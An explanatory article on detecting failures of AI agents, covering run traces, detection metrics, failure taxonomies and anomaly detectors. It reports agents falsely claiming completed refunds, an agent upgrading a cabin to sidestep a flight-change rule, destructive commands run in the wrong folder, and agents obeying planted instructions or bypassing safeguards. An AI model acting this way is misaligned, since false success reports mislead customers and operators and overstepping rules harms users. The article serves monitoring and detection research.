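# Detecting failures in autonomous AI agents when critical failures are rare

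## Agent runs, failures and the measures of a detector

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps with little human help, calling tools such as a database query or a web search and reading the results. Companies use agents to serve customers, write software and process applications. Some of these attempts fail, and the agent often ends a failed attempt with the same polite, confident message as a successful one. Failure detection means finding the failed attempts, either while they are under way or afterwards from their records. It draws on software monitoring and the statistics of diagnostic testing. The most harmful failures are rare and are also the hardest to detect. The agent itself may cause a failure, or an attacker may cause one by planting instructions in a page or e-mail the agent reads. The same detectors and measures of accuracy apply in both cases.

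### The run and its trace

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops. Many papers use the word trajectory instead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

Here I is the instruction and each triplet is one step. The model first writes its reasoning (r), then takes an action (a), usually a tool call, and the environment returns an observation (o). Because the reasoning in each step builds on everything that came before, a mistake in the second step becomes part of the input to the third. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an error in an early step can spread through a run and show only at the end, and that runs that fix software bugs often exceed 40 steps.

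*τ²-Bench* (2025) is a suite of test tasks in which agents work as customer-service staff. In one task, an airline customer has a basic-economy reservation for three people from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami. The customer wants a nonstop flight on the same day and is willing to pay for an upgrade. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights, but it allows a cabin change on any reservation if nobody has flown any part of it yet. The booking software does not enforce the rule on flight changes, so the agent has to.

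| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the fare class first. | get_reservation_details (OWZ4XL) | Basic economy, 3 passengers, flights HAT202 and HAT232 |
| 2 | These flights cannot change, but the cabin can. | update_reservation_flights (cabin: economy; flights: HAT202, HAT232) | Economy cabin, same flights |
| 3 | The reservation is now economy, so the flights can change. | update_reservation_flights (cabin: economy; flight: HAT041) | Economy cabin, nonstop flight |

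The agent then confirms the new flight to the customer and stops. Steps 2 and 3 follow the benchmark's reference solution, as reported in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026). Step 1 and the wording are illustrative, and the table leaves out the conversation with the customer.

A trace is the stored record of a run. It holds at least the name of each tool called, the arguments the agent passed, the text each tool returned and any reasoning text the model's provider reveals. Open-source tools such as Langfuse add the timing of each call, and OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for software logs, gives the fields common names. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) also records calls that the software rejected before they reached the environment, token counts (from which cost can be calculated), reasoning length and generation speed. Operators who run the model on their own machines can also store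 its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes, but customers who rent a closed model over the internet cannot.

Gaps in the trace limit any detector that works from it. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied a business-analysis agent that their own team operates. To save money, their first evaluation pass kept only the beginning and end of long answers, so for the longest reports the evaluating models received a median of about 6% of the text. Judged from these excerpts, about 90% of reports appeared free of internal contradictions. When the models evaluated 20 reports in full, they found contradictions in all but one.

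### Anomaly and failure

An anomaly is a run or step that departs from what is normal for its task. A failure is a run in which the agent misses its goal or does something it should not have done. Either can occur without the other, though people often use the words interchangeably.

The rebooking run above is unusual because it changes the same reservation twice, and the first change resubmits the flights the customer wants to get rid of. A detector that had learned only from simple rebookings might well flag it, even though the reference solution is exactly this sequence. Liu and colleagues define anomalies even more broadly, counting any run as anomalous if a shorter one would have reached the same outcome. A run that completes its task after a pointless detour is therefore an anomaly, but not a failure by the definition used here.

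Other failures occur in runs that look normal. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card, although the database has no record of this. Advani calls this false success and found it in 45% of the 393 failures among 1,797 airline runs on τ²-bench. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that a run that leaves something out also consists of ordinary text and tool use. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers actions that look normal and that the user requested, but that break a company rule because the rule depends on facts the agent never had, such as who the recipient of a document really is.

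Whether a run failed depends on a standard, and the standard may be unclear. The airline's policy is unclear on whether a reservation still counts as basic economy for flight changes after the customer upgrades. The answer key for the task above accepts an upgrade followed by a flight change, but the key for another task in the same suite requires a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a model using the same approach in a scenario where the key required a refusal. The benchmark scored the run as a failure, but Anthropic considers the approach a legitimate way to help the customer. Cao examined twelve runs of the rebooking task by three models and found that only one had received credit. Three others had reached the correct final booking with one call instead of two, and scored zero. Testing a detector against labels like these partly measures whether its verdicts match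 the annotator's interpretation of the policy.

A run can also fail despite a correct outcome. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts a database change as a near miss if the agent made it without first looking up something the policy told it to check, but the run still passed. For a standard agent on the airline tasks, 25.4% of the database changes in passing runs were near misses. A run with a near miss counts as a failure because the agent skipped a required check, even though the customer got the right booking. A run can still succeed if the agent makes an error and later repairs it, so *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) judges each step separately.

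### Silent and critical failures

A silent failure raises no error and ends in a normal-looking reply, though usage of the term varies somewhat. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) includes answers that omit information the user requested among silent failures, while *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* uses the term only for failed runs whose last step was correct when taken by itself.

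A critical failure is one whose harm is severe or cannot be undone. Liu and colleagues give corrupted databases and unauthorized transactions as examples. Silence and severity are separate properties. The imaginary $686 refund is silent but not critical, because the airline can still pay it once somebody notices. An agent that wipes a customer database and then crashes has failed critically, but the crash makes the failure easy to notice.

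Ordinary software monitoring watches for exceptions, slow responses and error codes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates this operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is running steadily, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it does what it is supposed to do. In a conventional program, operational monitoring gives some evidence about functionality, because a program will often throw an exception when it receives input it cannot handle. A language model writes a fluent continuation of almost any input, so it can fail at its task without raising an error.

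An agent's failure can begin with a tool that returns a wrong answer along with status code 200, which reports success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with queries containing plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Ten of the databases ignored at least one such filter and returned the count for the whole collection, up to 691 times too large, with status 200 and no warning. Counting other kinds of mistake, 11 of the 15 failed silently in some way. In a test environment with faults of this type built in, seven open models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of the affected runs.

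An error signal can be lost as it passes through an agent. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests. In one, a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page in place of news items. A language model read the page and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, which the system delivered to the user as a routine digest. The incidents went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and people discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and finding it strange. Wu included only incidents that initially went undetected, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often tests and health checks catch failures.

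Ren and Ahn measured the gap in their own agent. Their full method flagged 55 of 107 sessions as having some problem, while the rules that looked only at execution (task status, delivery, latency) flagged 6. The sample deliberately overrepresents difficult sessions, and a flag is not proof of harm, so the resulting 89% miss rate should not be treated as a general figure. Latency was informative, but unexpectedly the fast answers failed more often. In the agent's normal mode, 38.7% of answers that arrived within five seconds were delivery failures, against at most 0.2% of those that took between 10 and 120 seconds. An alarm for slow responses would have missed all of the fast failures. Unit tests miss failures in a similar way in code-writing agents. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks, with security requirements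 unmet even where the code passed its tests.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

A detector is any procedure that gives a run or a step a score for signs of failure. It may be a hand-written rule, a statistical model or another language model. The threshold is the score at or above which it raises an alert. Once somebody has established which runs really failed, every run falls into one of four cells, and the table of those cells is the confusion matrix. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 runs, of which 200 failed (close to the share in Advani's airline runs):

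| | Failed runs | Sound runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| No alert | 50 | 720 | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow.

- Recall is the share of failures that the detector flags: 150 / 200 = 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound runs that it flags: 80 / 800 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real failures: 150 / 230 ≈ 65%.
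- Accuracy is the share of all runs that it classifies correctly: (150 + 720) / 1,000 = 87%.

The false-positive rate and precision both concern false alarms, but they divide by different totals. The false-positive rate is the share of sound runs that trigger an alert, which here is one in ten. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Here about one in three alerts is false, and that proportion changes with how common failures are. Accuracy is the least helpful of the four measures, because a detector that never raised an alert would score 80% on these runs and catch nothing. A detector with high precision can also miss most failures. Ren and Ahn measured their execution rules at a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.33, so every alert was right but two thirds of the failures were missed.

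The unit of counting also has to be clear, because the failure rate depends on it. In the same agent, the same delivery failures affected 3.6% of single exchanges, 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users.

Moving the threshold trades missed failures against false alarms. If three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four sound runs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.8 catches one of the three failures with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 catches two failures but also flags one sound run. Advani reports the same trade-off for a small classifier that uses the words in a run to detect false success. Flagging the top 5% of runs gives 51% recall and 72% precision. Flagging 10% gives 72% recall and 50% precision, and flagging 20% gives 89% recall and 31% precision.

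These numbers can be checked against each other. The share of runs flagged times precision must equal the share of runs that failed times recall, because both products give the share of runs that are correctly flagged failures. For Advani's classifier at the 10% setting, this implies that about 7% of the runs were false successes. For the best language-model judge in the same comparison, which had a recall of 13% and a precision of 58%, it implies about 45%. The two were evidently tested on different mixes of runs. On the judge's mix, even a perfect detector that flagged 10% of runs could not have reached a recall much above 22%, so the classifier's apparent lead of 72% to 13% in recall overstates the difference between them.

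AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that problem because it does not depend on the proportion of runs that fail. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound run, with ties counting half. The toy example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The failure with score 0.9 outranks all four sound runs, and the other two failures outrank three each, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, one that guesses scores 0.5, and one below 0.5 tends to rank sound runs above failures. Advani's classifier reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data and the best judge reached 0.64, a smaller gap than the recall figures suggest but still a clear one. However, AUROC also covers thresholds that would produce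 too many alerts for a reviewer to check. Two detectors with equal AUROC can therefore differ widely in recall at a threshold whose alerts a team can handle.

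## Classifying failures by kind, cause and severity

Overall recall gives every failure equal weight. The detector in the 1,000-run example caught 150 of 200 failed runs, a recall of 75%. If 150 of the 200 failures were badly formatted replies and 50 were unauthorized refunds, the detector could have caught every formatting error and missed every refund. To find out, evaluators need to sort the failures into classes and measure recall for each class.

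A classification scheme, which many papers call a taxonomy, lists classes of failure and defines each one. Developers use its labels to train and test detectors. Counting the failures in each class helps a team decide what to work on first, and a failure's class can indicate who should fix it. For example, an engineer can fix a search tool that cuts off its results, but the company has to clarify a vague refund policy.

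### How researchers build and check a scheme

Annotators usually begin by reading traces of failed runs and noting in their own words what went wrong. They group similar notes, define each group, and use the definitions to label new traces. When two annotators choose different labels, they rewrite the definition and try again. Cemri and Pan (2025) developed MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from 150 traces, and much of the later work compares its classes with theirs.

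Models can do part of the work of classifying failures. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 3,211 failed debates. In each debate, several agents answered the same question, read each other's answers and revised their own. A small model wrote a summary of each debate, with short tags and supporting evidence. The team sorted the tags into six broad categories and clustered the remaining tags to find missing classes. As a check, three people annotated each of 200 debates without seeing the classes, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the fine-grained classes.

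A definition is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. Two annotators who label at random will still agree on many traces, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the label. Kappa ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. In one test by Pitre and colleagues, a model checked 304 debates for premature consensus, meaning that the agents settled on an answer without checking it. The model judged each debate twice, under nearly identical definitions, and the two verdicts matched in 81.2% of debates. The label applied to about 44% of the debates, so pₑ is 0.44² + 0.56² ≈ 0.51 and kappa is 0.62.

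Raw agreement is nearly useless for rare classes. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 1,000 runs as critical failures and never mark the same run. They agree on 980 runs, or 98%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is slightly below zero.

Three annotators using MAST reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high, but on only 15 traces. A class that occurs once or not at all in 15 traces barely affects the result. Pitre and colleagues allowed several labels per debate, so they used the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of labels both annotators chose by the number that either chose. Agreement between their annotators was 0.82 on the broad categories and 0.73 on the fine classes.

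The evidence for *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), another well-known scheme, is weaker. Its annotators labelled errors by span, the record of a single model or tool call. Reviewers then checked 63 of the traces and changed about 5% of the spans, which the team interprets as high agreement between annotators. But the reviewers started from existing labels, so their judgments were not independent, and most spans contain no error. If errors are as common in the reviewed spans as in the whole set (575 of 1,987 spans), about 330 of the reviewed spans contain an error, and the 62 changed spans equal nearly a fifth of that number.

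### The main schemes

MAST has 14 classes, which Cemri and Pan call failure modes, in three groups.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not recognizing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
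| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking nothing or only part of the result; checking incorrectly |

MAST's published collection contains 1,642 traces, but a model alone labeled most of them. Several of MAST's failure modes depend on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people or organizations and keep their own private context. Its classes match MAST's only approximately, often several to one. Some have no match in MAST, such as when nobody discovers that another agent has a useful capability. MAST's lost history, conversation reset and repeated steps also have no counterpart among such agents.

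A scheme published in September 2026 covers single agents as well as teams. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, divide ten classes according to where in the run the failure appears:

- Reasoning: the model lacks necessary information, uses the wrong information, overlooks something in its history or departs from its instructions.
- Control flow: the agent continues after finishing, stops before finishing or repeats steps without a reason.
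- Action: the action contradicts the reasoning before it, the agent calls a tool incorrectly or the tool fails while running.

Bi and colleagues label the decisive error, which they define as the failure whose consequences best explain the bad outcome. This differs from the first mistake, because capable agents repair many early mistakes themselves. (Finding the decisive error in a long trace is a problem of its own, to which a later section turns.)

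In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) label the first failure in each of 142 failed traces, ignoring errors that the agent corrects before they affect the outcome. The traces come from five benchmarks, which cover airline and retail service, file operations, customer records and medical records. To locate the failure, they divide each task into subtasks. The request "Change my flight tomorrow to the cheapest option" becomes four subtasks: retrieve the customer's profile, retrieve the reservations, find the cheapest flight and modify the booking. They divide the last subtask again, into judging whether the rules permit the change and carrying it out, because errors of judgment and errors of execution need different repairs.

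This analysis identified six failure modes. In a navigation failure, the agent does not find all the data it needs. In a state awareness failure, it is mistaken about where it is, such as which folder it is working in. In three other modes, the agent has the right information but miscalculates from a tool's output, misapplies a company rule or does not follow the user's instructions. The sixth mode is running out of the permitted number of turns or tokens. Each mode's share is based on a small number of failures. GPT-4.1 failed 12 of the 30 airline tasks, so a single run changes a share by 8 percentage points.

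*TRAIL* classifies the smallest units and has the longest list of classes, with 20 grouped under reasoning, system execution and planning. They include invented tool results, badly formatted output, expired or missing credentials, exceeded rate limits and repeated unnecessary tool calls. Its dataset contains 841 errors in 148 traces from web research and software repair. Annotators rated the impact of each error as low, medium or high. Liu and colleagues use a much coarser scheme, training their detector on only three types of anomaly.

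Security teams classify by risk. OWASP, a nonprofit organization known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, has published ten risk classes for AI agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial monitor that uses four of them as alert types:

- Tool misuse: an agent uses tools in unsafe or unintended ways, for example by chaining them dangerously or because of instructions planted in a document.
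- Identity and privilege abuse: an agent takes actions it has no authority for, sometimes because someone else has tricked it into lending its permissions.
- Cascading failures: faults spread between agents, or agents retry and loop without end.
- Rogue agents: an agent abandons its role, bypasses its safeguards or departs from its system instructions.

A fifth alert type covers excessive use of computing power, tokens or network capacity. These types do not separate accidents from attacks. Sending the wrong argument to a payment tool may count as tool misuse whether the agent made a mistake or obeyed a planted instruction.

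| Scheme | What receives a label | Basis of the classes | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST (Cemri and Pan) | Whole run, several labels possible | Weak point of a multi-agent system | 150 to develop the classes; 1,642 in the collection |
| Bi and colleagues | The step that best explains the failure | Reasoning, control flow or action | Tests on 184 public traces and on runs with injected faults |
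| Aegis (Song and colleagues) | First unsuccessful subtask | Exchange between agent and environment | 142 failed runs |
| TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues) | Every span with an error | Reasoning, system execution or planning | 148 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Whole debate, several labels possible | What went wrong in the group's discussion | 3,211 failed debates |
| OWASP classes, as used by Google Cloud | Session | Security risk | Live sessions |

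Counts from different schemes are not comparable because the schemes use different units. A run with one misread policy and six formatting errors adds one failure to the Aegis count and seven errors to the TRAIL count.

### The airline run under three schemes

In the rebooking run from the previous section, the agent upgraded a basic-economy reservation and then changed the flight. If the answer key requires a refusal, as it does for a similar task in the same suite, the published definitions lead to three different diagnoses.

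| Scheme | Label | Location | Who would probably act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Domain rule violation (invalid action) | Judging whether the flight may change, just before step 3 | Developers of the booking tool |
| TRAIL | Instruction non-compliance or goal deviation | Step 2, step 3 or both | Whoever writes the agent's instructions |
| OWASP classes | Tool misuse, rogue agent or no alert | The session | Security team |

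Aegis places the failure at step 3 because the policy permits the cabin change in step 2 when it is considered alone. A TRAIL annotator examines every span and could also object to step 2, since its only purpose was to get around the restriction. The choice of label is also partly arbitrary. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the overlap between two TRAIL categories, goal deviation, in which the system deviated from the task, and instruction non-compliance, in which it failed to perform the task and did something else. It also found that annotators marked related errors sometimes on the model's span and sometimes on the tool's.

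Under the OWASP classes, upgrading a ticket to avoid a rule could count as an unsafe chain of tool calls or as bypassing a safeguard. It could also count as neither, because the customer requested the change and paid for it.

The answer key for this task allows the upgrade, so the run is a success and Aegis assigns it no label. An agent that refused the customer would fail instead. Aegis would still label that failure a domain rule violation, but with the opposite subtype, lack of correct action.

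### Whether models can apply the labels

Labelling by hand is slow. Deshpande and colleagues spent nearly two hours per trace on annotation and verification combined, or roughly 280 hours for their 148 traces. Anyone who wants failure counts from thousands of runs therefore has to use a model to assign the labels.

Cemri and Pan found good agreement between their model annotator and human experts, with a kappa of 0.77. Other results are much worse. Bi and colleagues report that GPT-5.1, the best model they tested without additional structure, reached 18.15% accuracy on failure attribution. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three models the same final answers, reference answers and failure definitions, and the models disagreed about the detailed causes. When Pitre and colleagues gave models whole debates and asked them to assign the classes directly, the results were too unreliable to use. The models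 sometimes recognized broad categories, such as a failure to reach a sound consensus, but they did worst on the fine classes, which require working out, for example, whether a later reply repaired an earlier mistake.

The method of labelling explains part of the difference. MAST's annotator scored 0.77 when its prompt included worked examples and 0.58 without them. Pitre and colleagues got poor labels from whole debates but good ones from their card-based pipeline, which extracts the evidence and then matches it to a class. The pipeline scored an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for fine classes, measured against labels that people had agreed on. For one pair of label sets, F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard value, so the human annotators' Jaccard value of 0.73 on fine classes corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84. The pipeline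 therefore matched the agreed labels roughly as well as the annotators matched each other.

The number of classes also matters. An annotator using MAST chooses among 14 modes, while the debate scheme has about three dozen finer labels under its six categories. Cemri and Pan warn that annotators may confuse similar MAST modes.

A third part of the explanation is how the scores combine classes. A pooled score adds up the decisions on all classes, so common classes dominate it. In the debates, the class for misreading a tool's output accounts for 14 of roughly 15,000 label assignments. A labeller that never used this class would lose almost nothing in pooled F1, although its recall for the class would be zero. Direct labelling did poorly when each class was scored separately, which exposes such gaps.

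The two findings are compatible. A model with examples and a structured procedure can produce usable counts of common, broad classes, but its pooled accuracy is not evidence that it can recognize rare classes. For critical failures, a person should read every trace the model flags as critical and a sample of the rest. The problem remains in newer models, since the kappa of 0.62 calculated above measures the self-agreement of gpt-6-luna, a recent model.

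### Severity, reversibility and omission

Most of these schemes classify failures by what went wrong, not by how much harm it did. Failures in the same class can range from harmless to disastrous, depending on which tool the agent was using. In the file tasks that Song and colleagues studied, agents often lost track of their current folder and ran commands in the wrong place. This is a state awareness failure whether the command lists files, which wastes a moment, or deletes them, which may permanently destroy the user's work. The table shows other cases within the same scheme.

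| Illustrative failure | Aegis class | Action or omission | Can somebody undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the files in the wrong folder | State awareness | Action | Nothing to undo |
| Deletes files in the wrong folder | State awareness | Action | Only from a backup |
| Changes a flight against the rules | Domain rule violation | Action | Usually, while the old seat is free |
| Refuses an upgrade the rules allow | Domain rule violation | Omission | Yes, until the flight departs |
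| Orders a procedure after reading half a medical record | Navigation | Omission that leads to an action | Not once the procedure has taken place |

TRAIL's impact rating comes closest to measuring severity, but it describes an error's effect on the run. In one published example, the agent assumes without checking that a variable does not contain file paths, and the annotator rated this as high impact. The agent was only exploring source code in an isolated test environment, so the mistake could not harm anyone outside it. Annotators also rated each trace for security, and the ratings from all eight models had a correlation of 1.00 with theirs, even though some of the models could not correctly locate a single error. The most likely explanation is that the security ratings hardly varied because the traces contain hardly any dangerous actions.

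Several papers discuss recovery, which is easy to confuse with reversibility. Pitre and colleagues measure how often an error that appears during a debate is still present in the last round. Deshpande and colleagues describe failures of external services as hard to recover from, meaning that the agent cannot get back on course. An agent that deletes the wrong account can recover by noticing the mistake, apologizing and completing the original request, even though the account remains deleted.

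A harmful action leaves a tool call in the trace that software can check against a rule before it takes effect, but an omission leaves no call to check. When Song and colleagues tried to prevent rule violations, they found that a check inside the booking tool could block a forbidden flight change but could not help a customer whom the agent wrongly turned away, because the agent never called the tool. They had to add a note to the reservation data stating whether the booking could be changed. A later section covers repairs of this kind.

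An omission can do as much harm as an action. The medical tool in the same study returned only part of a patient's record by default, and agents often continued as if they had all of it. On the medical tasks, navigation failures made up 91% of all failures for GPT-4.1, 100% for GPT-4.1 mini and 90% for o3. The harm from a missed record depends on what the agent does next. Aegis separates omissions from actions only within its class for rule violations, so an annotator who wants to make this distinction for every failure has to record it in a separate field, along with the severity of the harm and whether anyone can undo it.

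### Why frequency counts favor common failures

A team with a table of failure counts will tend to work on the most common failures first. In TRAIL, formatting errors and instruction non-compliance account for 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. Both belong to the output generation group, where annotators rated about 44% of errors as low impact. System execution errors are rare, but Deshpande and colleagues point out that some of them, such as failures of external services, can be catastrophic. If 350 formatting errors cost $2 each to correct and one wrongly deleted account costs $20,000, the formatting errors cost $700 in total, far less than the single deletion.

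Even among common errors, frequency is a poor guide to which ones make runs fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs. With Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps occurred in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, while incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates. However, agents kept to a wrong interpretation after someone had corrected it in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. These differences cannot be found in a collection that contains only failed runs.

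Failure counts also change with the software around the model. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran existing benchmarks through one common agent framework. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate on a set of database tasks rose by 26.6 percentage points, apparently because a structured interface replaced a text format that the benchmark software often could not parse. Labelling only the first failure also distorts the counts, because it hides whatever would have gone wrong later. When Song and colleagues improved the medical tools, GPT-4.1's navigation failures fell from ten to none, but four runs failed by running out of tokens, which had not happened before.

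The greatest difficulty with critical failures is that the classification scheme may omit them because they are too rare to appear in the sample. If one failed run in 1,000 involves a particular kind of irreversible harm, a random sample of 142 failed runs has an 87% chance of containing no example of it. Pitre and colleagues tested how quickly classes appear as the sample grows. Fifty debates contained all the broader categories but only 81% of the finest classes. Five hundred debates contained 95% of the finest classes, and some were still missing from samples of 2,000.

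The criteria researchers use to evaluate a classification scheme can discourage classes for rare failures. One criterion that Pitre and colleagues adopted rewards classes that cover at least 5% of the collection. This is reasonable for a list of typical failures because it discourages classes that exist for a single odd case. But critical failures are rare, so applying the criterion to them would count against the classes an operator most needs.

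Reading more traces is therefore a slow way to find classes of critical failure. An operator can write the classes in advance by going through the agent's tools and noting what each could destroy, disclose or spend. Deshpande and colleagues propose modifying existing traces to contain catastrophic, irrecoverable failures, which would provide examples for annotators and detectors before such a failure happens in deployment.

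## Detecting departures from normal runs

Training a detector on labeled failures requires examples of the failures it should catch, which are scarce for agents. Annotating each TRAIL trace took nearly two hours, and a critical failure that has never happened has no examples. Sound runs are far easier to collect because an agent that mostly works produces them every day. Developers can therefore describe what sound runs look like and flag any run that differs greatly from them. Statisticians call this one-class learning because the training data contain only one class of run.

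Every detector of this kind needs a set of trusted runs, which are runs the operator knows succeeded, for example because the database ended in the correct state. The developer chooses something to measure, works out its normal values in the trusted runs and scores each new run by its distance from those values. The trusted runs also determine the threshold for flagging a run. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 10% and has 100 trusted runs, the threshold is the score that only ten of them exceed. The method uses no failed runs, so it may flag a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

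The methods differ mainly in what they measure. Some use the average meaning of a run's text, some the order of its steps, some the sequence of tool calls, and some the numbers inside the model.

### Averaged text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Several of the detectors below use a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces 384 numbers per text. The simplest one-class detector embeds every step of a run, averages the embeddings, and applies a standard outlier method to the average to get one score for the whole run.

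In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested three such methods on agents' plans, which list actions but not the tools' outputs. GPT-5 created the faulty test plans by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into sound plans.

- An isolation forest cuts the data at random points and counts the cuts needed to separate one plan from the rest. Outliers need few. It reached an F1 of 0.53.
- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the normal data and flags whatever lies outside. It reached 0.55.
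- A variational autoencoder compresses each average into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. Outliers reconstruct badly. It reached 0.69.

About 46% of the test plans were faulty, so a detector that flagged every plan would have had an F1 of about 0.63. The isolation forest and the support vector machine had lower F1 scores than that, and their precision (0.43 and 0.45) was no better than random flagging would give.

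Averaging the embeddings of a run's steps is the main reason a bad step can go undetected. Suppose one number in the embedding is near 0 for normal steps and 5 for a bad step. In a run of 20 steps, a single bad step raises the average to only about 0.25. If the averages of normal runs already vary by about 0.3 from one task to another, this run won't stand out. Averaging also discards the order of the steps. An agent that issues a refund and then checks whether the customer is entitled to it gets the same average as one that checks first.

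Advani next retrained the embedding model to place each task close to its own plan. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the model was still insensitive to the order of steps, and training on one plan format made it worse on another.

### Models of the sequence

Advani then built Trajectory Guard, a detector that processes the steps in order. It has two parts, called towers. The task tower turns the embedding of the user's request into a list of 128 numbers. The trajectory tower is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that updates its own list of 128 numbers after each step. The final list summarizes the plan, and a second GRU produces a reconstruction of every step from it.

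Training on 5,752 sound plans minimizes the sum of two losses:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive loss concerns whether the plan suits the task. For each task, it compares the distance to the task's own plan with the distance to a plan for some other task in the same batch:

L_contrastive = max(0, distance to own plan − distance to other plan + 1)

If a task lies 0.4 from its own plan and 1.1 from another, the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the other plan is at least 1 farther from the task than the task's own plan is. The reconstruction loss measures whether the steps form a normal sequence, using the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed steps. A plan counts as anomalous if it lies far from its task or if the network reconstructs it badly.

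Advani also trained the network with each loss alone. The contrastive loss gave an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction loss gave 0.75, and the two together gave 0.92. The losses evidently capture different faults. For example, a plan for cancelling a phone contract may be coherent but wrong for a customer who asked about roaming charges.

Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor. The language models that Advani called over the internet for comparison took 557 to 735 milliseconds, and the best of them scored slightly higher, with an F1 of 0.95. Trajectory Guard gets worse as plans get longer. Its F1 was 0.96 on plans of two to five steps and 0.87 on plans of 11 or more, because it summarizes every plan in 128 numbers, regardless of length. As a result, it reconstructs long, sound plans badly and raises false alarms. Runs that repair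 software often exceed 40 steps, so this is a serious weakness for some of the agents that most need monitoring.

There are other reasons for caution about the 0.92. Advani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on plans with GPT-5's inserted faults, so the detector did use examples of failure, although artificial ones. Inserting steps also makes a plan longer, and the comparison includes no detector based on length alone. On two outside collections, Trajectory Guard had a recall of 0.86 for attacks and 0.92 for failures in multi-agent systems. Neither test included sound runs, so the false-positive rate on those collections is unknown. A network trained on plans from one source may flag plans from any other source as unusual, whether or not they failed.

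*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a method that scores a run while it is under way. At each step, the method records a crude embedding of the text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and facts about the action such as its type, its duration and whether it returned an error. A recurrent network trained on normal runs predicts these values for the next step, and the size of the prediction error is that step's surprise. Most of the network's connections are random and fixed, so training takes 1.7 seconds.

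A slow drift off the task may make no single step very surprising. Dubey therefore accumulates surprise with a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + qₜ − κ)

Here qₜ is the surprise at step t, in standard deviations above its normal level, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With κ = 0.5, four successive steps with a surprise of 1 give totals of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. A threshold of 1.8 raises an alert at the fourth step, although no single step was remarkable. The total falls back toward zero during a normal stretch.

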